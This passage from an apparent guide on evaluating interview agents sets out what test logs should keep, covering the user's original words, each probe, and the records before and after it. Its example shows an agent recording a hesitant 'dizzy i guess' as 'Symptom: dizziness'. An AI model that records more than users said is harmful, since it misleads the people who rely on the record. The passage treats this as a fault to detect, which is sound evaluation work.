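They recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Anugraha and colleagues followed a similar order. SparkMe did better than MimiTalk with simulated workers, and real workers also rated SparkMe's coverage higher (4.37 compared with 3.14 out of 5). Simulated users are a reasonable way to find an agent that repeats itself or asks three questions at once, but a developer needs real users to find out whether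 an agent's questions put words in people's mouths.

### What the log must keep

None of these tests is possible if the agent overwrites "off" with "dizzy". Its log has to keep the user's original words, each probe, and the answers before and after each probe. For the user with the new pills, the log might look like this.

| What to keep | Example | What a tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The original words | "the new pills make me feel off" | Judge whether the report was vague |
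| The entry before the probe | Symptom: blank | See what the record would have been without a question |
| The exact probe, with any options | "By 'off', do you mean dizzy, sick, tired or something else?" | Grade the question |
| The reply, word for word | "dizzy i guess" | Check whether the entry goes further than the user did |
| The entry after the probe | Symptom: dizziness | Count how often questions change the record |

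The example reply is hesitant, but the record "Symptom: dizziness" doesn't show that. A tester who has both the reply and the record can decide whether the agent should have recorded the symptom as uncertain.

The original words may not be the user's own. In the study of hour-long interviews, a language model had rewritten three participants' answers before the researchers received them. One person had dictated the answers, and another had submitted summaries. A log should therefore note whether the user typed a message, dictated it or pasted it from another program, if the agent can tell.

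The log also has to separate the agent's words from the user's. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) tested models that classify clinical interviews. On one widely used dataset, one type of model scored 0.88 when given only the interviewer's side and 0.85 when given only the participant's. An analyst who gives a model the whole conversation may therefore be measuring the questions more than the answers.

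Finally, the log has to include the reports that the agent did not ask about. Without them, a tester could count agent A's 85 useful questions but not the 15 vague reports it let through.
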